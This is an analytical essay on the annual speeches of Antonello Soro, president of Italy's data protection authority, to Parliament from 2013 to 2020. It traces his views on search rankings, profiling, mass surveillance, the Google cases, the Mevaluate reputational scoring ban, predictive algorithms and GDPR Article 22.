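# Antonello Soro's annual speeches to the Italian Parliament on data, algorithms and AI, 2013–2020

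## The office, the yearly speech and the eight texts

Antonello Soro is an Italian politician who was president of the country's data protection authority from 2012 to 2020. Its full name is Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (guarantor for the protection of personal data), and Italians call it the Garante. Each year the authority's president presents a report on its work to Parliament and gives a speech. Soro gave eight of these, from 2013 to 2020. During those years, Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by US intelligence, an affair known in Italy as Datagate. The European Union also replaced its data protection law, a scandal broke over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in election campaigns, and a pandemic pushed work, school and some court hearings online.

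Soro spoke about big data, meaning very large collections of information that computers search for patterns, and about profiling, the use of data about a person to sort them or predict their behaviour. Over the years he gave more space to artificial intelligence. The speaker, the audience and the occasion hardly changed, so comparing the eight texts is a fairly reliable way to trace how one European regulator came to think about algorithms.

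### The Garante and its powers

Italy's first general law on personal data took effect on 8 May 1997, and the Garante began work that year. Since 2003 most of the rules have been in a single statute, legislative decree 196, usually called the privacy code. A panel of four runs the authority. The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two members for seven-year terms, and the four choose a president from among themselves. Soro (2017), in *Persona, diritti, innovazione*, distinguished the Garante from regulators that oversee a single industry, because its task is to protect one fundamental right in every area of life. Its cases therefore range from hospital records to search engines.

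The panel rules on complaints, orders organisations to change or stop what they do with data, fines them, and reports suspected crimes to prosecutors. Its inspectors visit companies and public offices, sometimes with a special unit of the Guardia di Finanza, the financial police. Soro inherited stronger sanctions than the early panels had. In *Discorso del Presidente* (2009), his predecessor Francesco Pizzetti told Parliament that the maximum fine had recently risen from €60,000 to €300,000, and to €1.2 million in the most serious cases.

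The Garante also gives opinions on draft legislation. Since 2018 it must be consulted on primary legislation, but its advice is not binding. In *L'universo dei dati e la libertà della persona*, Soro (2019) said that talks with the Garante had improved the text on the "citizens' income", a new welfare benefit. He said its objections to general biometric checks on public employees had met much more resistance.

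In 2013 the panel took 606 decisions and the authority carried out 411 inspections, according to the Italian Data Protection Authority's *Annual Report 2013 / Press Memo* (2014). The Italian Data Protection Authority's *Annual Report 2015* (2016) records 692 decisions and 303 inspections for 2015. Although inspections fell, the number of administrative violations charged doubled over the same period, from 850 to about 1,700. Fines came to a little over €4 million in 2013 and about €3.5 million in 2015, which is very little compared with the revenues of the internet companies Soro discussed so often in his speeches. Most complaints were about telephone marketing, banks, credit bureaux, cameras and employers, not those companies. When Soro talked about search rankings or artificial intelligence, he drew more on a few prominent cases, and on reading and argument, than on the daily caseload.

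### The change of law in the middle of the series

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law that now governs most uses of personal data. It came into force on 24 May 2016, almost exactly halfway through Soro's presidency, and applied from 25 May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive, which set aims that each member state had to write into its own law. The states had done so unevenly, whereas a regulation applies directly and in the same words in every state. A companion directive covers the use of personal data in policing and criminal justice.

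In the 2017 speech, Soro explained the main changes the GDPR makes. A company outside the EU has to comply if it offers goods or services to people in Europe or monitors their behaviour, so an American platform can no longer use the location of its headquarters to avoid the rules. The older law mostly provided remedies after harm had occurred, while the GDPR makes organisations assess risks beforehand, build protection into the design and default settings of their systems, and answer for the result. In exchange, many prior checks by the authorities disappear, as Soro pointed out in *Proteggere i dati per governare la complessità* (2018). People also gain rights, among them the right to move their data from one service to another and to contest automated decisions, which software makes about them without meaningful human judgement. National authorities now sit together on a European Data Protection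 Board, which can take binding decisions as well as give advice.

The effects on the Garante's work were quick. In 2015 it received 49 notifications of data breaches, all from electronic communications companies, because few other organisations had to report them yet. In the 2018 speech Soro said that notifications had risen by more than 500% since 25 May, and in 2020 he gave a count of 1,443. Fines also grew. In the 2020 speech he mentioned one of more than €27 million for abusive telemarketing, several times the authority's total for 2013.

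In 2013 Soro expected the EU to finish the reform by early 2014, but it took two years longer. Until it was finished, he was arguing for powers he did not have. In 2016 and 2017 the law existed but did not yet apply. Only the last three speeches describe a regulator that could apply the new rules.

### The long report and the short speech

Article 154 of the privacy code requires the Garante to report on its work every year. The report is a thick volume. The contents list of the Garante's *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal Garante e sullo stato di attuazione del codice* (2013), which covers 2012, runs past page 370 and includes sections on schools, genetic data, police databases, tobacconists' shops and the sorting of household waste. The speech is a separate text of perhaps fifteen small pages. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal Garante e sullo stato di attuazione del codice*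 (2015) lists it as its own item at the front. The report is the better record of what the authority did, but the speech contains what the panel most wanted politicians to hear, and the general claims about algorithms and power appear there.

Soro's audience included legislators and, in 2015 and 2017, the President of the Republic. He regularly used the occasion to object to legislation in front of those responsible for it, starting in 2013. In that year's speech, *Address by the President of the Italian DPA, Mr. Antonello Soro*, he promised loyal cooperation with the institutions that had elected the panel, then criticised an amendment that had removed companies and associations from the code's protection.

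Soro made nearly every judgement in the speeches as "we", meaning the panel. He occasionally used "I" for a request or an example. At the end of the 2013 speech he thanked his colleagues and said that the panel had always reached shared solutions, partly because of the "different accents" its members brought to the work. A single sentence therefore can't safely be read as his private opinion. His three colleagues were Augusta Iannini, Giovanna Bianchi Clerici and Licia Califano, and the official memos name the same four people in 2014 and in 2016. In 2019 Soro still presented the report as the last of "our mandate". The changes in tone and subject are therefore unlikely to be due to new members, and outside events and the new law are a better explanation.

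Soro, born in 1948, had been mayor of Nuoro in Sardinia, a regional councillor and, from 1996 to 2012, a member of the Chamber of Deputies, according to *Antonello Soro* (2015), a one-page curriculum vitae. Parliament elected him to the panel in June 2012, and the other members made him president in July.

Soro's seven-year term should have ended in 2019, and he presented that year's speech as his last. The volume that the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2020) sent to Parliament a year later opens with another speech, in which he explained that a government crisis and then the pandemic had stalled the vote on successors. Parliament repeatedly postponed the vote for short periods, and for much of the extension the panel could handle only ordinary business. *Privacy, parla Antonello Soro. Sfide post Covid*, a comment by Vincenzo Vita also printed in the daily Il Manifesto, called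 the extension then in force the fourth. Pasquale Stanzione followed Soro as president and gave the next yearly speech.

### Dates and titles

The Garante's website dates the first speech 11 June 2012, which cannot be right because Soro did not become president until July of that year. The text also cites a decree of March 2013 and reacts to "news from the USA", which broke in June 2013, about the blanket surveillance of telephone and internet traffic. The website most likely has the wrong year, as 11 June 2013 fits everything in the text.

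Soro probably gave the 2017 speech on Tuesday 6 June. The printed version doesn't give the day, but Vita commented on the speech in Il Manifesto on Wednesday 7 June. The same paper's column on the 2016 speech, which Blitz Quotidiano reproduced, had also appeared on a Wednesday, the day after the event.

Parliament's stamps do not help with such questions. The report for 2014, for example, reached the presidency of the house on 16 December 2015, almost six months after Soro spoke about it.

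| Date | Title or occasion | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 June 2013 (probable) | Address on the report for 2012 | Search rankings, the commercial use of identity, first reaction to US surveillance |
| 10 June 2014 | Speech on the report for 2013 | Datagate, the large internet providers, personal data on public bodies' websites |
| 23 June 2015 | *Persona vulnerabile* ("The vulnerable person") | The data economy, checks on Google, anti-terrorism laws |
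| 28 June 2016 | Speech on the report for 2015 | Mass data collection, cybercrime, internet monopolies, the newly adopted GDPR |
| 6 June 2017 (probable) | *Persona, diritti, innovazione* ("Person, rights, innovation") | Twenty years of privacy law, artificial intelligence, scoring by software |
| 10 July 2018 | *Proteggere i dati per governare la complessità* ("Protecting data to govern complexity") | The GDPR in force, Cambridge Analytica, algorithms and freedom |
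| 7 May 2019 | *L'universo dei dati e la libertà della persona* ("The universe of data and the freedom of the person") | Surveillance, rule by algorithm, rivalry between the US and China |
| 23 June 2020 | *Protezione dati, emergenza, democrazia* ("Data protection, emergency, democracy") | Rights in the pandemic, contact tracing, digital sovereignty |

The speeches of 2013, 2014 and 2015 have official English versions. The others are in Italian only. The English titles in the table and any English wording from the speeches of 2016 onwards are unofficial translations.

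### What Soro inherited

In his 2017 speech, twenty years after the first privacy law, Soro returned to a question from the Garante's first report to Parliament, a challenge that he said came back every day. Stefano Rodotà, the jurist who was the Garante's first president, had asked whether everything that is technically possible is also ethically permissible, politically and socially acceptable, and legally admissible. Legality comes last in the list, and a practice can be legal but fail the other tests. A regulator who takes the question seriously will have something to say about technologies that no statute yet covers, which helps explain why Soro's speeches range so far beyond the authority's formal business. *Persona vulnerabile* (Soro, 2015) had already used similar terms, describing data protection as the key to a balance between technical feasibility and legal acceptability, and between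 ethics and progress.

Pizzetti, president from 2005 to 2012, is a better comparison for judging how much Soro added. The Italian Data Protection Authority (2011) published his speech of 23 June 2011 in English, and it already contains much of what looks like Soro's own thinking. Pizzetti called data an essential component of a person's being, and four years later Soro told Parliament that people are their data. Pizzetti compared smartphone owners to Little Thumbling, the fairy-tale boy who leaves a trail of white pebbles. He warned that businesses lose physical control of their files when they move them to the cloud. He described security bodies that regard less freedom as the price of safety, and he listed profiling by cookies, the small files that record a person's browsing, among the matters Europe still had to settle. Profiling was already a concern in 2009, when Pizzetti announced binding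 rules for telephone companies that were sorting customers by consumption, habits and even income bracket, often without the customers' knowledge.

The 2011 speech does not discuss how software selects and ranks information, and the word "algorithm" does not occur in it. Two years later, Soro devoted a whole section to the claim that algorithms are not neutral. He argued that people who search online find only what others have decided they can find, by criteria that the companies do not disclose. People at the Garante may have thought about ranking before 2013, but the two speeches show that the subject entered the yearly address to Parliament with Soro.

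The two men also saw different sources of danger. Pizzetti worried a great deal about users, who exposed their own lives and watched other people's until everyone risked being both controller and controlled. In his 2013 speech, Soro pointed to a handful of companies that he called over-the-top operators, naming Google, Facebook and Amazon. He said they were practically monopolists and dealt with states on an equal footing.

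Their remedies differed accordingly, though less sharply. Pizzetti preferred warning and informing to banning, and suggested that online services carry risk notices like those on medicines. He also wanted international rules. Soro agreed that users should know more, but doubted that they could defend a constitutional right on their own while the services they used were free. He wanted the companies to open their data processing to scrutiny, and looked to the European regulation, then a draft, to require this.

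## 2013–2015: Search engines, profiling and the Snowden revelations

### 2013: Who decides what people find

In the official English text of the 2013 speech, the section on search engines is headed "Algorhythms [sic] Are Not Neutral". Soro began by disputing that new technologies inherently spread democracy. He agreed that the internet gives people an unprecedented chance to learn and to exercise political rights, but said the leading companies set limits on this by choosing how to rank information and whether to include it at all. Users don't know the criteria, so they can't tell what is missing or why one page comes before another, and the ranking may push them towards certain decisions without their noticing. Soro said it is hard to speak of a free internet as long as the criteria stay secret.

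Soro's argument holds even if search companies act in good faith, because any rule for ranking pages favours some over others. He objected that private companies choose the rule and keep it secret. He gave no example of a skewed ranking and no estimate of how much rankings change what people think or do. He also did not address a practical problem with full disclosure, which is that the people most interested in the criteria would be those trying to push their own pages up the results.

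Soro said the same companies could already match the data they held on their users to help producers fit goods to what consumers were likely to want. This was making them the only brokers between producers and consumers. He called the business "the commercial exploitation of identity". He thought that people lose control of their data once it is in a company's databases, and that the trade in data creates standard models of identity, which leave people less room to decide for themselves who they are. The second claim is much bigger, but he gave it only one sentence in 2013.

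The speech also dealt with old news that keeps appearing in search results. For years the Garante had asked newspapers to hide outdated articles from general search engines without deleting them. In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice went further in the Google Spain case and let people ask the search engine itself to remove links. Soro welcomed the judgment, and in 2015 he told Parliament that search engines had refused 73% of requests in the first year. When people appealed, the Garante usually agreed with the refusal. This arrangement is slightly at odds with his 2013 complaint, since the company that decides how to rank pages now also makes the first decision on which links to remove.

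### 2014: How a profile comes to stand in for a person

A year later Soro (2014), in *Big Data and Global Surveillance*, described profiling as a process that starts with the traces people leave: the pages they visit and how long they read them, what they share, what is in their email accounts, the routes and bodily functions that apps record, and even their mood, which some sensors can pick up. Cheap storage and permanent connection make all this easy to keep and combine. Algorithms then sort the data into categories, match items from different sources and build a profile. Other companies, including search engines, select which parts of it the world sees.

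Soro thought that, to anyone who knows a person only through data, the profile is the person rather than a double existing alongside them. It can therefore affect that person's relationships and prospects, and how others remember them after death. He said that algorithms file people away as if they were abstractions, "unable to be free".

The language is heated, but the Garante had just handled a case that illustrates the mechanism. Italy's tax agency was using an "income-meter", which estimated what people earned from what they spent. The Italian Data Protection Authority's *Stato di attuazione del Codice in materia di protezione dei dati personali* explains that when the agency did not know someone's spending on books, leisure or meals out, it assigned them the average measured by the national statistics office. A taxpayer could therefore face questions about the habits of an average household.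 The Garante ordered changes, and Soro told Parliament that they had prevented unlawful profiling based on estimated expenses. He did not object to automated analysis as such. In the same year, the Garante allowed a town to install "intelligent" cameras that raise an alarm when someone lingers near monuments or public buildings, provided that the town adopted certain safeguards.

In his 2014 speech, Soro also extended his argument about monopoly. He said that offering free services in exchange for data allows an ever smaller group of companies to predict and direct what individuals decide, and gave targeted advertising as his example. He expected this commercial power to become political power, outside any democratic rules, but did not say how.

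### Datagate and Italy's own intelligence services

Snowden's documents gave Soro a stronger example of what can happen to commercial data. Prime Minister Enrico Letta described two of the programmes to the Chamber of Deputies in November 2013 (Italy's Practice, *A Statement by the President of the Council of Ministers*, 2013). Under PRISM the US National Security Agency (NSA) could monitor internet communications across the world, and under Tempora British intelligence reportedly tapped undersea cables. PRISM relied on data held by large American internet companies. Soro argued that data collected to sell advertising becomes attractive to security agencies, until the two uses are hard to separate. Companies gather far more about people than most governments would dare to ask them for, and the state then needs only a law giving it access. He therefore thought it dangerous for any democracy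 to have both giant internet companies and emergency anti-terrorism laws.

Soro had first commented within days of the first leaks. In his 2013 speech he said that blanket surveillance of people under no suspicion was a serious matter even when used to fight terrorism, and that the Garante had contacted its European counterparts about joint action. According to the Garante's full report for 2013, the joint body of European data protection authorities wrote to the European Commission about the US programmes on 7 June and again in August. By 2014 Soro was calling Datagate a point of no return and the reverse of 11 September, because the attacks had made people accept limits on their freedom in return for a feeling of security, and the leaks made them doubt that exchange.

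The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has no power over the NSA, so it pressed the Italian government. It reports taking three steps in 2013. On 23 July it gave evidence to the parliamentary committee that oversees the secret services. On 22 October it wrote to the prime minister, asking the government to find out whether the NSA had spied on Italians, even incidentally. On 11 November it signed an agreement with the Department of Information for Security (DIS), which coordinates Italy's intelligence agencies.

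The agreement responded more to an Italian problem than to an American one. A government decree of January 2013 had given the agencies systematic access to public and private databases. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the agreement required the agencies to tell the Garante which computer archives they could enter. They also had to report any data they had obtained from private network operators for cybersecurity purposes and used to identify someone. They could ask the Garante for advice, and the agreement ran for two years.

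Soro called the agreement unprecedented in Europe and hoped it would be a model for the government's security policy. Rocco Panetta, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, praised it as a "great signal of transparency". The public learned less than the Garante did, however. The Associated Press (2013) reported in *Italy pledges to improve data privacy protection* that the government's announcement gave no details of what the two sides had agreed. The published terms deal with keeping the Garante informed and give it no veto over what the agencies collect. Soro and the department renewed the agreement in 2017, and LineaEDP reported a further version that took account of the GDPR.

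### Two cases against Google

In 2014 Soro cited a €1 million fine on Google as a sign that nobody can break the law online and get away with it. The fine concerned Google's Street View cars and had little to do with algorithms. In 2010 the cars had driven around Italy taking pictures, and people could not recognise the cars in time to avoid being photographed. The Garante ordered Google to mark the cars and announce their routes three days ahead, according to its *Google pays 1-million-Euro fine imposed by the Italian DPA* (2014). Google complied but was still fined for its earlier conduct.

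The Italian Data Protection Authority's *Injunction and Order Issued Against Google Inc* (2013) explains the amount. For repeated violations involving a very large database, the law allowed a fine of between €50,000 and €300,000. The panel chose €250,000, then multiplied it by four, the most the law permitted, because the smaller sum would have had no effect on a company with a turnover above $50 billion. The resulting €1 million fine equalled roughly a quarter of an hour of Google's revenue. Google had argued that it ran one privacy policy for the whole world and could hardly satisfy every national law, and that the press had already told most Italians about Street View. According to Telecompaper's *Google pays EUR 1 mln fine in Italian Street View case* (2014), Google said after paying that the fine concerned an old case and that it had done everything the regulator asked at the time.

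The other case was much closer to the speeches. Google had changed its privacy policy so that it could combine a person's data from Gmail, YouTube, Google Maps and its other services. Soro told Parliament in 2013 that the Garante was investigating this with other European authorities. In July 2014 the panel ruled that Google needed people's prior consent to use their data for profiling and had to tell them plainly that it was profiling them for marketing, according to the Italian Data Protection Authority's *More Safeguards for Google Users in Italy*. Soro was the rapporteur, the member who presents a case to the panel.

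Google had 18 months to comply, until 15 January 2016. In February 2015 the Garante approved a protocol for checking its progress, which required quarterly updates and allowed the Garante to inspect the changes at Google's headquarters in California. According to the Italian Data Protection Authority's *Google to comply with the privacy measures*, the main requirements were that Google write a clearer privacy notice for each service, keep old versions of its notices accessible to users, and set fixed times for deleting data. A Google spokesperson said that the company had engaged fully with the Garante throughout, according to 9to5Google's *Google agrees to Italian regulatory checks following data collection privacy investigation* (2015). The first visit to California took place in May 2015. Soro told Parliament that the protocol was the first of its kind in Europe.

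The protocol was an achievement for a small authority with weak fines. But it relies heavily on notice and consent, and in 2013 Soro had doubted that users could protect themselves while the services were free. It also did not address his original complaint, since it did not require Google to disclose how it ranks search results. The European Commission did address ranking when it accused Google, in a competition case, of favouring its own shopping service. Soro welcomed that case in 2015. He added that Europe's dependence on foreign technology was largely its own fault, because it had been slow to build a competitive digital market.

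### 2015: Vulnerable data and the first mention of AI

In *Vulnerable Person*, Soro (2015) said that people in a digital society are their data, so when the data is vulnerable, the person is too. His examples cover two kinds of vulnerability. One is ordinary insecurity, such as identity theft or criminals who lock a computer and demand money. The other is accurate information reaching the wrong people, as when a patient with HIV has to apply for a fee exemption at the health office where he or she works, and a colleague may see the diagnosis.

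Soro listed household devices, wearable sensors, drones and location tracking, and said that people risked becoming mere material for companies to observe and profile. The official English translation is slightly unreliable here. In it, profiling serves to "better target" a person's choices, which sounds like marketing, but Soro's Italian phrase, *condizionarne le scelte*, means to influence or condition those choices. The translation also uses "determine" to describe what algorithms do to key decisions in economics, politics and daily life, while the Italian verb, *orientano*, means that they steer them. Soro's claim about the purpose of profiling was therefore stronger than the English suggests, and his claim about the power of algorithms was weaker.

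Just after this, Soro mentioned artificial intelligence for the first time in any of the eight speeches, in part of one sentence. He said that the changes in daily life revive the question of how people relate to machines. He mentioned a repressed fear that AI could become autonomous and a temptation to let technology make decisions that belong to people.

Soro raised the fear of autonomy without saying what an autonomous system might do or whether he thought one likely, and immediately went on to warn against hostility to technology. He gave more support to the worry about delegation. On the same pages he described algorithms that steer everyday choices, and later in the speech he said that requests to be forgotten raise problems that technology alone cannot solve. He also asked Parliament to ensure that monitoring equipment at work did not turn into profiling employees. But he did not say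 which decisions belong to people, and he gave no example of a machine taking one over. In 2015 he was using a new term, AI, for a concern he already had about algorithms.

His proposed remedies were public education and an international agreement, a kind of Kyoto Protocol for data.

### Does bulk collection work?

The 2015 speech's argument about surveillance rests mostly on the claim that privacy and security support each other. Soro argued, partly on practical grounds, that large stores of data attract attackers, so a state that collects less has less to defend. He added that investigators with too much unsorted material find it harder to see what matters. He wanted the services to choose their targets by level of risk. In 2014 he had said only that massive data collections do not automatically produce better investigations. In 2015 he told Parliament, relying on a European judgment and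 an American report, that bulk collection was undemocratic and basically ineffective.

The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the EU's data retention directive on 8 April 2014. The rights group Digital Rights Ireland had started one of the two cases in 2006, over the records of its own mobile phone, and more than 11,000 people had joined the other, in Austria. The directive made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not the content of messages, for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court said that such records, taken together, allow very precise conclusions about a person's habits, movements and relationships, and are likely to make people feel under constant surveillance. It ruled the directive invalid because the directive did not limit this intrusion to what was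 strictly necessary (*The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid*, 2014).

That supports Soro on proportionality, the test that a limit on a right must go no further than its aim requires, but not on effectiveness. The judges accepted that the records give the police extra opportunities to solve serious crimes, and called them "a valuable tool for criminal investigations" in a passage that the Council of the European Union later quoted. After the ruling, the EU's home affairs commissioner, Malmström, pointed out in *Data retention directive* that the Commission had reached a similar view in 2011.

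On effectiveness, Soro cited the President's Review Group, the expert panel that President Obama had set up after the leaks. Among other things, the panel examined the NSA's collection of American telephone records. It reported that telephone companies handed over the details of calls every day, without names or content, and that the NSA kept them for five years. An analyst could search the archive only from a "seed", a number reasonably suspected of being linked to a terrorist organisation. The search returned every number in contact with the seed over the five years, and usually every number in contact with those as well. If each number has 100 contacts, one seed leads to as many as 10,000 others. In 2012 the NSA used 288 seeds.

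Evidence from the US supports Soro's case. Ross (2013) reported for ABC News that the panel recommended ending the programme because it was "not essential to preventing attacks". A month later, a US privacy oversight board concluded that it had "shown only limited value", according to Common Dreams (2014). The NSA had already closed a similar programme for internet records in 2011 because the results did not justify the cost.

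Defenders of the archive replied that it let investigators look back at the contacts of a person nobody had noticed before, whereas targeted collection starts only once someone is under suspicion. The US government said that this closed a gap the attacks of September 2001 had exposed. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA and a member of Obama's own panel, wrote in December 2013 that the programme "would likely have prevented 9/11" had it existed. The Center for Security Policy's *A Critique of the Recommendations* quoted him with approval and added that the four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees, from both parties, rejected the panel's advice. PCLOB, the oversight board, later noted that two of its five members had also opposed closing the programme before an adequate alternative existed.

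Morell's claim is a guess about events that did not happen, and two official reviews with access to secret material had found little evidence that the programme was useful. But Soro overstated what the panel had proved. "Not essential" does not mean useless, and the finding concerned only one programme. The panel also credited other NSA work with preventing attacks. PRISM, which Soro had singled out in 2014, operated under a different law and collected the communications of foreigners whom the NSA had selected. A defender could call that targeted collection. The American law professor Peter Swire defended PRISM as a "reasonable and lawful" response to changing technology in a December 2015 white paper on the website of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Soro's legal argument was therefore much stronger than his practical one.

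Soro thought the United States was moving towards the European view just as Europe was abandoning it, and gave new laws in Spain and France as examples. In *Data Protection Authority*, the Italian civil liberties coalition CILD welcomed the speech as a rare one by a public figure that did not play on fear, and complained that Italy had so far avoided a debate on mass surveillance.

Parliament listened to the Garante once that year, while turning an anti-terrorism decree into law. Members had added clauses on remote interception, on preventive wiretaps for any online crime, and on keeping traffic data for much longer whatever the offence. After the Garante objected, Parliament dropped the first clause and amended the other two, although Italy later adopted a six-year retention period.

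## 2016–2018: Artificial intelligence and decisions made by software

### 2016: Terrorism, platforms and no AI

Soro gave the 2016 speech five days after the British voted to leave the European Union. The news agency ANSA (2016) quoted him recommending the EU's new data protection rules to the whole world as the "authentic compass in a connected world". He also warned that cybercrime could now endanger people's physical safety and said it cost the world economy €500 billion a year.

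Soro was more careful about terrorism than before. In 2015 he had called bulk collection basically ineffective. Now he told Parliament that not all limits on freedom help to prevent terrorism, a claim that is easier to defend because it allows that some do. *Cybercrime e "Grande Fratello", allarme del Garante* (Razzante, 2016) reports him saying that politicians had responded to terrorist attacks by suggesting laws to monitor everyone's communications remotely, and that the panel had warned of a slide towards totalitarianism. In 2017 he argued that privacy makes investigations more effective, because investigators who collect less choose better targets. By then the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that states may order companies to keep traffic data only for targeted purposes. Italy still kept its six-year retention rule, which Soro called a missed opportunity in 2018, though he did not mention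 terrorism by name that year.

In his 2016 speech, Soro said that data protection is to the digital society what workers' rights and concern for the environment were to industry in the last century, a comparison that Vita quoted with approval in *Privacy delle mie brame*. Labour and environmental laws made companies bear costs they had been passing on to others, while allowing industry to continue. Soro wanted data protection to do the same with platforms that profit from profiles of their users.

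Press accounts of the speech do not mention artificial intelligence. The Italian Data Protection Authority gave journalists a list of the year's main topics, which included online profiling and the monopolies of the "Net giants" but not artificial intelligence.

### 2017: AI as a subject in its own right

In January 2017, Soro told a conference that robotics, augmented reality and connected objects would push data collection well beyond its already unprecedented levels. In *Big data e privacy. La nuova geografia dei poteri*, Soro (2017) spoke of a "new geography of powers", a phrase he used again in Parliament. In June, he devoted a substantial part of his annual speech to AI for the first time.

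Soro began with the benefits of artificial intelligence. He said that machines that process natural language and learn by themselves could make dealing with computers more natural and improve people's skills and ability to think. But he worried that cameras now recognise people, classify their behaviour and react to it, as well as recording them. In 2014 the Garante had let a town install cameras that detect loitering, and three years later Soro described such equipment as a general feature of city life. He also expected machines to replace workers, even in the most complex jobs, and thought the social consequences would be very large.

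Soro said the law was struggling to keep up, citing the EU's attempts to define the legal status of robots. In February 2017 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Soro praised the effort but took no position on the proposal. A year later he again asked whether a machine could make unpredictable choices of its own and become a legal subject, but he didn't answer the question.

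Soro used the term AI loosely. He applied it to wearable devices that researchers said would soon let people write with their brains and hear through their skin, though these are mainly sensors and interfaces. He was more precise about software used to judge people.

### Software that predicts reoffending

Soro said that courts were tempted to hand their work over to science as an act of faith, even though science, however exact, does not include the concepts of responsibility, guilt or fairness. His example was the use of algorithms to predict whether an offender will commit another crime, which he said had recently caused controversy in some American states.

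He named no system, but the best-known dispute at the time concerned COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that an imperfect score generally cannot be fair by both measures when two groups reoffend at different rates. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges keep using COMPAS, although its formula was secret, as long as the score did not determine the sentence.

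Soro's objection would apply even if the software were unbiased, transparent and perfectly accurate, because a forecast of what a person will do is not evidence of what they deserve for something they have already done. This is a good argument about punishment, but it is weaker for bail or parole, where judges have to estimate future risk anyway under the law. Soro did not compare the software's forecasts with those made by judges.

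### The reputational rating case

In Italy the panel had just blocked a scoring system before it started. Mevaluate, a group of two companies and a non-profit association, planned a web platform that would give people and businesses a "reputational rating". The platform's stated purpose was to counter fake profiles and let others check how trustworthy someone was. Mondaq's *DPA Bans Reputation Databases* lists suppliers, contractors, employees and business partners among those it would rate.

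The platform would take documents that users uploaded and information collected from the web. It would sort this material under headings for criminal, tax and civil matters, and for work and civic engagement, with another for individuals' education. An algorithm would then use the material to calculate an overall reliability score, which others could look up along with the supporting documents.

In June 2015, Mevaluate asked the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali whether it needed authorisation. The Garante's *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali* (2016) banned all present and future use of personal data for the service. Soro and three other members adopted the decision on 24 November 2016.

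He gave Parliament several reasons. Reputation is too complex to reduce to a calculation, and an algorithm that "reviews" a person like a product sets a dangerous precedent. The scores could easily misrepresent people and so irreparably harm their dignity, social life and work. He also doubted that users would be acting freely when they uploaded their documents, since they would fear the consequences of having no rating. For example, a contractor could hardly refuse a score if all its competitors had one.

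The case then went through the courts for years:

| Stage | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Garante, November 2016 | Total ban |
| Court of Rome, first ruling | Mevaluate wins in part |
| Court of Cassation, May 2021 (order 14381) | The Garante wins; the case returns to Rome |
| Court of Rome, second ruling | The Garante wins; consent is invalid |
| Court of Cassation, October 2023 (order 28358) | Mevaluate wins; the ban falls |

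The Rome court's first ruling had left the market to judge the quality of the algorithm, according to Creatori di Futuro's *L'algoritmo deve essere trasparente, la Cassazione rilancia il GDPR*. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, rejected that in 2021. It held that consent must be free, informed and specific to a clearly identified use of data, as *La Cassazione sul "consenso algoritmico"* explains. Joining a platform is therefore not valid consent to its algorithm if people cannot find out how it works and what it takes into account.

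The Rome court applied this strictly. QuotidianoPiù (2023) reported that the court found the description of the algorithm in Mevaluate's published rules insufficient for valid consent. In 2023 the Court of Cassation disagreed and decided the case in Mevaluate's favour instead of sending it back again.

The two Cassation orders are consistent. A company cannot rely on consent to a scoring method it keeps hidden, but it can meet the requirement by publishing the method. Publication may help the person who consents very little, since few people could work out from a formula how a missing certificate or an old lawsuit would affect their score. Rapisarda (2023), in *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali*, argues for transparency that goes beyond reproducing the formula. Brutti (2024), in *Mito del consenso e rating reputazionale*, adds that a right to an explanation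 is not always an effective remedy.

The outcome was bad for Soro's wider argument. He had objected mainly to the idea of scoring people and to the damage a wrong score could do, but consent became the central issue in the litigation. The judges also applied the Italian code as it stood in 2016, so their rulings do not directly decide what the GDPR would allow.

### 2018: "Human opinions" in mathematical form

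In 2013 Soro said that algorithms are not neutral because companies choose how to rank information. In 2018 he gave a more general reason, that algorithms are "human opinions structured in mathematical form" and reflect their designers' preconceptions. As a result, he said, discrimination by software can become discrimination in society. His wording closely resembles a line in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), where the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics".

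The phrase covers only some of the ways software goes wrong. In Soro's own medical example, bad data is enough to cause harm, whatever the designer believes. If someone misclassifies the cases used to prepare a diagnostic system, it will give patients wrong and perhaps fatal diagnoses. He also asked whether an algorithm should decide which patients deserve treatment and which have too poor a prognosis. As with reoffending, that is a moral question that better data would not settle.

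In 2017 Soro had worried about machines replacing workers. He now thought the greater danger was the "robotisation" of the workers who remain. He gave the example of food delivery riders, who are managed by an algorithm and have no human employer they can assert their rights against.

The Garante had dealt with a less futuristic form of staff monitoring in post offices. A queue management system also let more than 12,000 authorised people see, store and extract data on every employee serving customers at a given office, at any time. The Garante banned it as disproportionate because managing queues was a legitimate reason to use software but did not justify monitoring staff continuously.

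### Article 22 and its limits

In 2018, Soro relied on the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions as a remedy. He said that people could contest such decisions, learn the logic behind them and have a human check them, at least as a last resort. The main provision, Article 22, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A typical example is the refusal of an online loan application without human involvement.

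An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Separate articles require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

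The word "solely" is an obvious weakness in article 22. The article does not apply if an employee reviews each case and has real power to change the result, and outsiders can't easily tell a real review from routine approval. The consent exception also raises the same difficulty as the Mevaluate case. The article does not cover Soro's first complaint about algorithms, because the order of search results is not normally a decision about the person searching. The companion directive for police and criminal courts has a similar rule. Soro welcomed Italy's decision to add criminal penalties for discriminatory profiling in investigations.

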